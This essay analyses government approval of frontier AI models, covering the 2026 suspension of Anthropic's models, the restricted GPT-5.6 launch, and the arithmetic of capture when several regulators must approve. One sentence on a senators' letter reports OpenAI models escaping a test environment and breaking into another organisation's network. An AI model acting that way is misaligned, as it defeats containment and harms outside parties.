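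The formal order, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

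Over the next 18 days the company and the government negotiated in private. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two kinds of concession that Anthropic had made. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. These promises go well beyond fixing the reported problem, though Anthropic described some of them as continuing work it already did with the government.

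Officials justified the order by saying that Mythos-level models could help hostile actors attack computer systems, and that someone had shown a way around Fable's protections. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the national security agencies could prepare their own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could mean almost anything.

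Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding was minor. It tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic chose what to show her and what to publish about CAISI's view, so neither her opinion nor CAISI's reported view is fully independent evidence. But the government has not published a technical case that would let outsiders check either side's claims.

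### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model met similar resistance two weeks later, though the government issued no order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

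OpenAI agreed, though Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that nobody outside knew what made a customer eligible.

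CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for July 9. A White House official denied any approval, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

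That may be legally correct. But OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market after Anthropic declined to withdraw them voluntarily, and a company in that position can't treat a request as optional. If no permission exists, the government also never has to justify refusing it, and the company has no decision to appeal.

### What critics and Congress objected to

Two think tanks with very different politics reached nearly the same conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued that the arrangement was a disguised licensing system, and possibly worse than an open one, because a licensing law would at least require published reasons and a route of appeal. Londoño also warned that companies that avoid the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case only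 partly supports this warning, because Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. The company got into trouble for refusing a later request to withdraw the model.

The progressive Center for American Progress worried more about who would benefit. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August and kept it secret. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center pointed out that secret rules could let officials name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also block one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center accepted that the action against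 Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

In June, House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal authority, technical evaluations and evidence behind the order. According to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, the four signers wanted a reply by June 26 and included Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped present the first FRONTIER Act.

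On August 4, five Democratic senators were still asking for the standards and legal authorities, in a letter led by Kirsten Gillibrand and also signed by Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner. They acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network. But they argued that even a justified intervention does harm when nobody can predict it, and that customers might turn to Chinese models that seem more dependable (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

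### Whether the suspension was capture

Carpenter and Moss's tests of benchmark, shift and intent give different answers here.

No statute set up an AI approval gate in June, so the nearest benchmark for judging the suspension of Fable 5 is the purpose of export controls, which is to keep dangerous technology from adversaries. The suspension served that purpose only if the model gave adversaries something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest it did not, but officials evidently thought it did or feared it might. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision met this benchmark without seeing the officials' evidence.

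The government's policy changed twice in June, each time after new information. It raised no known objection before June 9, forced the models off the market on June 12 after Amazon's report, and allowed them back on June 30 after the safeguard was improved. An honest regulator that heard about a possible danger on a Thursday night and had no test results of its own might have done the same, perhaps too hastily.

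Intent is the hardest part to settle. The administration had a motive, because it had been fighting Anthropic since February and the president had publicly called the company "radical left". The remark about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" could refer to a safety problem or express resentment of a company that would not defer. But OpenAI had much better relations with the White House and still spent almost two weeks in a restricted preview, which suggests that officials were also worried about capability. OpenAI complied when asked and Anthropic did not, so the harsher treatment of Anthropic could reflect either its refusal or the earlier feud. The public record shows government action and a change of policy, but it does not establish political capture. The Commerce Department's internal file might, if it showed who asked for the order and whether CAISI had examined the evidence first.

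Amazon's role makes the case harder to classify. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and is a major investor in Anthropic, and its stake gave it a reason to protect Anthropic. But it also develops competing models, which gave it a reason to slow Anthropic down, and as a large cloud provider it had reason to fear attacks. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often seek its advice on security and declined to discuss the details. Competitors can be useful informants because they have the skill to find faults and no reason to hide them. But if an authority acts on their reports before running its own tests, any company with the right contacts can start a suspension.

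### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that made the administration's informal oversight more permanent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

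The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*.

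The six companies that signed the September accord are to report incidents and hire outside auditors. They are also to form internal safety teams and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

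These pledges are voluntary, but the officials who collect them hold other powers over the same companies. Ferguson's FTC is already investigating AI safety, as Gold reports in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (2026). Michael negotiated with Anthropic over military use and wrote the memorandum defending its designation as a supply chain risk. On September 3, a week after the California court struck the designation down, he announced that it remained in effect at the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He is now building the system through which Anthropic and its competitors will report their security failures. The Force also has some ties to industry, since Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's backers.

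None of this shows that the Force has misused its position. Its December deadlines are public and the same for all six companies, so anyone can notice if officials excuse one company and punish another, which nobody could do in June.

### China's openly political gate

China has required approval of public generative AI services since August 2023, and the written criteria include political content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which decides on applications, is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission, so the party does not need to capture it. A company whose service could influence public opinion assesses the service and applies through the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests before the national office decides. The rules exempt services not offered to the public in China.

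The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. A technical standard from February 2024 turned these rules into numerical tests, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

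The CAC publishes a list of the services it has approved, 346 by the end of March 2025, but no list of refusals, so little is known about how often it refuses or why. Companies evidently cannot tell from the written thresholds which of their answers caused a refusal. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed at the first attempt for unclear reasons. The team asked other companies what to change, and the model passed after months of adjustments.

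A Chinese refusal on political grounds would not be capture under the benchmark used for the American cases, because Chinese law gives the gate a political purpose. The benchmark can be used to detect officials who depart from the law, but not a faction that has written its own interests into the law. If an American majority passed a statute requiring frontier models to be free of "woke" content, an authority could enforce it faithfully and still serve one party.

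## When adding a second or third approver reduces the risk

Under concurring approval, two or more separate bodies must each agree before a developer may release a model. A company with a dangerous model then has to win over all of them instead of just one, but a faction that wants to block a safe model needs to win over only the weakest.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that overlapping agencies, which administrative reformers regarded as waste, could make government more reliable in the same way. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable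 than any of its parts. Landau added that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield geometric increases in reliability, so a few spare units can make a system much more reliable (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose n bodies review each model, and an outside interest has probability p of capturing any one of them. Assume for now that capturing one body makes it no easier to capture another, and that a body nobody has captured always decides correctly. If every body must approve, a company can get a dangerous model through only by capturing them all:

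chance of false approval = pⁿ

A faction that wants to block a safe model fails only if all n bodies stay free, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of false refusal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three bodies and p = 0.2, the chance of a false approval is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the chance of a false refusal is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.488. A single authority would have a 0.2 chance of each. Requiring all three to approve therefore makes a false approval 25 times less likely but a false refusal more than twice as likely.

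Under a two-of-three vote, a captor must win at least two bodies, whether to force an approval or to block one. If each body independently has a probability p = 0.2 of being captured, there are three ways to win exactly two, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, and one way to win all three, with probability 0.008. The total risk is 0.104, about half that of a single authority. The vote reduces the risk only if p is below one half, and increases it if p is above one half.

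Nobody has measured p for a real agency, and the chance that a company captures a body to get approval may differ from the chance that a faction captures it to block approval. The figures are useful for comparing voting rules but not for predicting how often capture will happen.

### What a common cause does to the numbers

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how the assumption of independence has misled engineers. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together, provided their failures are independent. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, so the aviation industry thought the loss of all four practically impossible. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four within minutes, though they restarted after the plane descended out of the cloud. In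 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because the software on both had produced a number too large for it to handle.

Agencies can fail together if one president appoints all their heads or if they all rely on the same developer's test results. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in a theoretical model that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. Similarly, three approvers chosen by one person could all be good or all be bad.

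Engineers often account for shared causes of failure with a "beta factor", the fraction of each part's failure risk that it shares with the others. Anderson, Stott and colleagues apply it to rocket valves for NASA in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*. One valve opens on command with probability 0.95. Two valves side by side, either of which is enough, raise this to 0.9975 if they fail independently. With a beta factor of 3.09%, the probability is only 0.9961, so the chance of failure rises by more than half, from 0.25% to 0.39%.

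Suppose that 30% of each approving body's capture risk comes from a common cause.

- The common cause captures all three bodies with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
- In the other 94% of cases, each body faces a separate risk of about 0.149. This keeps its total risk at 0.2, because 0.06 + (0.94 × 0.149) = 0.2.
- The chance that all three fall separately is 0.94 × 0.149³, or about 0.003.
- Adding 0.06 and 0.003 gives a chance of about 0.063 that the captor holds all three.

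| Rule for release | False approval, independent bodies | False refusal, independent bodies | False approval, 30% shared risk | False refusal, 30% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| All three must approve | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.063 | 0.421 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Any one of three may approve | 0.488 | 0.008 | 0.421 | 0.063 |

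Requiring unanimity still prevents more false approvals than relying on a single authority, but the risk is about eight times what the simple formula predicts, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding more bodies hardly helps. Even with ten, the chance of a false approval is 0.06, because the common cause captures all ten at once. Making the bodies more independent helps much more. If only 10% of the risk is shared, three bodies have a 0.026 chance of a false approval. Even two such bodies, at 0.053, have a lower risk than ten bodies with 30% shared.

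Legislators considering a second approver should first ask who appoints, funds and informs it. Anderson and colleagues recommend redundant parts that respond differently to the same stress, but warn that dissimilar parts cost more and can fail in new ways. For approvers, that might mean being appointed by different bodies and using separately designed tests. A second agency adds little protection if it relies on the first one's report and answers to the same president.

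Someone also has to decide what happens when the approving bodies disagree. Downer points out that backup systems need a mechanism to detect failures and switch between parts, which often has no backup itself. On a British Midland 737 in 1989, that mechanism was the crew. When one engine failed, they misread the signs and shut down the healthy one. The plane crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. If a White House office settles disputes between three approving agencies, a faction can capture that office instead of the agencies.

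### Honest mistakes by several reviewers

Most reviewers will make mistakes even if no one has captured them. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining their decisions. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one accept it. In a polyarchy, either of two decision makers can accept it alone. If each independently accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is higher unless p is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Requiring approvers to concur works like a hierarchy. If a developer could take a refused model to another licensing body, the system would work like a polyarchy.

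Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to committees of any size and ask how many votes a project should need. The answer depends on how common bad projects are, how much harm they do compared with the benefit of good ones, and whether members tend to approve bad projects or reject good ones. If members make both mistakes equally often and projects are worth zero on average, a simple majority is best. When bad projects are more common or more harmful, the committee should require more votes.

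The safety test from earlier examples catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly fails one in ten safe ones. Suppose each reviewer designs its own test of this quality, and developers submit 1,000 dangerous models and 9,000 safe ones over many years. A single authority approves 100 dangerous models and refuses 900 safe ones. If two of three reviewers must approve, they approve 28 dangerous models and refuse 252 safe ones. If all three must approve, they approve one dangerous model but refuse 2,439 safe ones.

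Moving from a two-of-three vote to unanimity stops 27 more dangerous models and 2,187 more safe ones, or 81 safe models for each dangerous one. The change is worth making only if a dangerous release does at least 81 times as much harm as a safe release does good. For a model that caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophe in the July FRONTIER Act, this would be true only if a typical safe release were worth less than about $12 million to the public. An engineered pandemic would easily do enough harm to justify the change. The case for unanimity is therefore strongest for a short list of extreme dangers and weak for ordinary product risks.

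This calculation assumes that the reviewers' tests are independent. Three reviewers who run the same flawed test will all miss the same models. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that committee members have the same aims and differ only in judgment. Their results therefore support majority voting as a safeguard against honest mistakes, but they don't show that it resists capture.

Approval is more like a rocket launch decision than like Landau's airliner, which was already in the air and had to keep flying. Officials can launch an unsafe rocket or hold back one that was fit to fly. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and used it to study NASA before and after the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the FDA. Politicians tell both agencies to avoid major accidents without holding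 back useful technology. An AI approval authority would face the same two demands, and pressure on it could easily shift towards strictness after a disaster and towards speed after a few quiet years.

Adding parts to guard against both errors is expensive. Anderson and colleagues describe a fire-suppression system planned for the International Space Station, which would have piped carbon dioxide to each rack of equipment. NASA's rules required a spare valve in case one stuck shut. But carbon dioxide can suffocate a crew, so the rules also required protection against a valve opening by accident. The design ended up with four valves per rack, which made the system so heavy, complicated and costly that NASA gave the crew a portable extinguisher instead.

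### Why separate information makes collusion harder

An official who discovers a failed test may hide it if the developer can offer more than the government pays for honest reporting. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing the monitoring of a firm among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator then has less freedom to make private deals.

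The earlier example shows why. Hiding a failed test was worth $60 million to the developer, which had to spend $6 to give an official $1 of benefit. If a single evaluator runs both a hacking test and a biology test, and the model fails only the hacking test, the evaluator knows that staying silent about the failure would clear the model for release. The evaluator can then ask for favours that cost the developer up to $60 million and are worth up to $10 million to the evaluator.

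Suppose separate bodies run the hacking and biology tests, and neither knows the other's result. If the model has also failed on biology, it faces a long delay anyway, and silence about hacking might be worth only $6 million to the developer. The hacking evaluator doesn't know whether the model failed on biology, so a demand the developer would accept in either case can cost the developer no more than $6 million. Such a demand is worth at most $1 million to the evaluator, so the government would need a reward of just over $1 million to keep that evaluator honest, down from $10 million. That is still far more than a promotion is worth to most civil servants.

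The result holds only if regulators make what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. An evaluator willing to risk a refusal could ask for more. In the example, the protection would also disappear if the two bodies compared results before either had reported. But they sometimes need to compare results, because two mildly worrying findings may add up to a serious one. A law could require each body to file its findings before it sees the other's.

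Giving two evaluators separate information offers much less protection against political capture. A president who appoints both can order each to stay silent without having to work out what that silence is worth.

### How extra approvers can make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts told Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons. The guards may share a weakness (common-mode error), each may work less hard because others are on duty (social shirking), and people may take greater risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas by adding guards to a simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of them, including common-mode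 error.

Social shirking could easily cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a single authority misses 10% of dangerous models when it knows nobody else will check its work. With two authorities, each assumes the other will be careful and misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than the single authority. The pair does better only if each misses less than about 32%. Overcompensation would add to the problem if developers tested their models less thoroughly because they expected several agencies to find the faults.

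*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political superior who decides how many agencies should handle a task, and agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort. Extra agencies help when the agencies want something different from what their superior wants. They help less if even one agency already has similar aims, because the others may leave the work to it, and several agencies can then achieve less than one would alone. A superior who can take the task away from a disobedient agency may not need a second one. That finding assumes that the superior has good aims, but under political capture the superior is the source of the danger.

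Having several approvers also makes it harder to assign blame. After a dangerous release, each can say it relied on the others for the part of the assessment that was wrong. A developer facing an unjustified delay may not know which body to complain about. This weakens the reputational pressure on every reviewer. It can also help a faction, because the president can blame an agency for a refusal that the White House privately requested.

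Adding approvers increases delay even if nobody intends it. If each of three bodies finishes a review within six weeks 80% of the time, all three finish within six weeks only 51% of the time. Reviewing in sequence saves some effort, because later bodies don't review models that an earlier body has refused. With the 10,000 models above, three reviewers would carry out 25,500 reviews instead of 30,000. But three six-week reviews in a row take 18 weeks, which may be a large part of the time before a developer's next model is ready.

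Duplicate approvals also burden applicants. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy in public-private partnerships in China. If the same is true of AI, extra approvers could put smaller labs at a disadvantage and so give the largest labs part of the protection from competition that they might otherwise seek through capture.

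### When one authority does better

A single authority is better when expertise is scarce. In an earlier example, 20 specialists worked in teams of ten on each model. If those 20 were split among three bodies, none would have enough people for one full review. All three would then depend on what the developer tells them, which gives them a common cause of failure.

One authority may also do better than several if the legislature can make it unusually hard to capture. With 30% of the risk shared, no number of approvers brings the chance of a false approval below 0.06. A single authority with a capture risk of 0.06 matches that limit, and its chance of a false refusal is also 0.06, compared with 0.421 for three bodies that must all agree. The government might therefore achieve more by spending the money for extra agencies on better pay, staff and testing equipment for one.

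Adding weaker bodies to a strong one can increase the risk. Suppose a well-protected authority has a capture risk of 0.05, and Congress gives two poorly protected agencies, each with a risk of 0.3, an equal vote on releases. If two votes out of three decide, the captor can ignore the strong authority and capture the other two. The chance that the captor controls at least two of the three is 0.111, more than double the original risk. Requiring unanimity avoids this added risk of false approvals but lets either weak agency block a safe model.

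A second body can be useful even without a vote. Acquisition Talk argues that overlap between organisations exposes mistakes that a single organisation would never notice, citing American military launches, which cost over $400 million on average before SpaceX offered a cheaper alternative. Similarly, an independent laboratory that tested every model and published its results would make a captured authority easier to spot, and a faction that took over the laboratory could not use it to stop a release.

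### The difference between starting and stopping

A legislature that fears lax approval may want to require every body to agree before a model is released, and let any one body halt it afterwards. A company with a dangerous model would then have to capture all the bodies and keep control of them, because a single honest one could take the model off the market. This asymmetry makes sense for safety because officials can lift a mistaken halt, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

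The same design helps a faction that wants to punish a developer. The faction has a 0.488 chance of controlling at least one of three independent bodies when the developer applies, and it gets further chances after release. If each body faced a fresh 0.2 risk in each of two presidential terms, the faction's chance of controlling at least one at some point would be 0.738. A halt can also do lasting harm before anyone lifts it. The controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

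The effect of adding approvers also depends on whether the law treats silence as refusal or consent. If a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act required several approvals, a hostile committee could block releases by cutting one body's budget until it could no longer finish its reviews. Under a law that lets a developer proceed unless a body objects, the same cut would remove one possible objector. The remaining bodies could still stop a dangerous model, so a faction that wanted lax treatment would have to silence them all.

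Legislators could limit abuse of the power to halt by letting any one body impose a short suspension but requiring two of the three to extend it. With independent bodies and p = 0.2, a faction would still have a 0.488 chance of being able to force a short halt, but only a 0.104 chance of being able to extend it. However, a company with a dangerous model would need to control only two bodies, instead of all three, to get it back on the market when the suspension ended, which raises the chance of its being able to do so from 0.008 to 0.104. The law would also have to stop one body from issuing a new suspension each time the old one expired, for instance by requiring new evidence.

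## Requiring several agencies of one government to agree

Congress often gives several agencies a part in the same decision, but they do not all have to have a veto. Under concurring approval, every agency must say yes. Under consultation, a lead agency asks the others for their views and then decides alone. Congress can also divide the subject matter, so that each agency judges one kind of risk, or let companies choose their regulator. For a frontier model, the four arrangements would work like this:

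| Arrangement | Who can release | Who can block | If an agency does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurring approval | All the agencies together | Any one of them | The model waits, unless the law sets a deadline and a different default |
| Consultation without a veto | The lead agency | The lead agency | The lead agency goes ahead without the advice |
| Divided subject matter | All the agencies, each for its own subject | Any agency, within its own subject | The model waits, or nobody checks that subject |
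| Choice of regulator | The agency the company picks | Only that agency | The company waits or applies elsewhere |

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes several arrangements that fall between advice and a veto. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams, may reject another agency's recommendation only if following it would conflict with the law, and it must publish findings to support that conclusion. Under the Endangered Species Act, the wildlife agencies give other agencies an opinion that is formally advisory. But an agency that ignores it risks penalties and a defeat in court, so the opinion can work as a veto.

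Dividing the subject matter between agencies does little against industry capture. If one agency tests only for hacking ability and another only for help with biological weapons, a developer whose model is dangerous at hacking needs to capture only the first. A faction that wants to block a safe model can use either. The division does bring in specialists, and Laffont and Martimort showed that splitting information between evaluators weakens an evaluator's position in a private bargain. But a second agency can catch the first one's false approval only if both test for the same danger.

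### What happens when an agency is silent

An agency may miss a deadline because it is short of staff or because someone has told it to stall. Under the pesticide law that Freeman and Rossi describe, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consult two departments about its proposed rules. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA has to publish their comments and its response. If a department replies late, the EPA no longer has to do this for its comments and can go ahead with the rule.

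American merger review also allows a deal to proceed if the government doesn't act. Companies planning a large merger notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and usually wait 30 days. If neither agency asks for more information, the companies may close the deal. A request for more information extends the wait, much as Frances Kelsey's requests extended the review of thalidomide.

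When two agencies must approve a model, the rule for missed deadlines matters a good deal. Suppose an outside interest has a 20% chance of capturing each agency, independently, and an uncaptured agency decides correctly but misses its deadline 10% of the time. If silence counts as refusal, a dangerous model is approved 4% of the time, but a safe model is refused 48% of the time, with about 12 percentage points of that due to lateness alone. If one approval is enough once the other agency has missed its deadline, wrongful refusals of safe models fall to about 37%. Approvals of dangerous models rise to 7.2%, because a company that has captured one agency then needs only the other to miss its deadline.

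Legislators could instead send unanswered applications to a more senior official, but then a captor would have a reason to cause delays and pressure that official. Silence is also harder to challenge than a refusal because the agency gives no reasons. A law could at least require an agency to state in writing, before the deadline, which test it has not finished and why.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

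The best evidence on how two agencies treat the same company comes from American banking. State-chartered banks answer to both their state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the state and federal agencies took turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months for larger ones and every 18 for smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule determined which agency examined a bank next, the paper could compare state and federal ratings of the same bank without the comparison being skewed by weak banks choosing lenient examiners.

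Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and the rotation applied only to banks last rated 1 or 2. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Judgments about frontier models may involve even more discretion.

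Strictness did little visible harm, since banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations but their lending grew at the same rate. Leniency may have done more harm. Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress when federal examiners had rated them worse than state examiners had, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect.

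Before the rotation, many of these banks had faced state and federal examiners together every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar national banks and savings institutions over the eight quarters before and after the change. The rotating banks' ratings improved, while they held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Since supervision seems to have become more lenient when the stricter agency was present only half the time, two AI authorities should review every model together instead of taking turns. Banks also appear to have adjusted their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If AI authorities alternated, a developer could save its riskiest model for the more lenient one.

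This evidence does not show that banks had captured the state examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, since states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. State examiners were more lenient where they had less training and experience, and where unemployment was high, probably because closing a bank would hurt the local economy. A second agency is therefore most useful when it has its own skilled staff and is concerned about different people than the first agency is.

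State regulators disputed the study, objecting that two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to *Sumit Agarwal*, an article about the research. Those ties are a good reason for others to repeat the analysis, but they don't explain why the banks that federal examiners had marked down were more likely to get into trouble later.

### When companies choose their supervisor

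The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, supervised savings institutions (thrifts) and depended on their fees. A lender could come under its supervision by changing its charter. In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, announced it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), some people considered the OTS more tolerant. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the government's inquiry into the financial crisis, say that Countrywide's previous supervisors had been looking harder at its property appraisals and had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage.

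Washington Mutual was the largest institution under the OTS, and its fees paid for 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. A Senate investigation found a 2007 email in which the OTS director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Between 2004 and 2008 the agency identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The agency took its first formal enforcement action on September 7, 2008, and closed the bank 18 days later, in the largest bank failure in American history.

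Washington Mutual had a second federal supervisor, the FDIC, which insured its deposits and could rate the bank independently. But from 2006 the OTS kept FDIC staff out of its examinations of banks it considered sound. It denied the FDIC's examiner access to Washington Mutual's data, refused for months to give him a desk there, and rejected his requests to see loan files. The FDIC downgraded the bank on its own a week before it closed, and the OTS followed the same day. Levin was making a case against the OTS, but much of the evidence came from OTS staff emails. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

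If a second AI authority had to ask the first for access to a model, the first could keep it out just as easily. The law would have to give the second authority a right to obtain the model and the developer's records directly.

### Separating promotion from safety

Sometimes the conflict of interest is inside a single agency. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress split it in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, but it inherited most of the old commission's safety staff and rules.

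After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks. The agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to spare the owner money.

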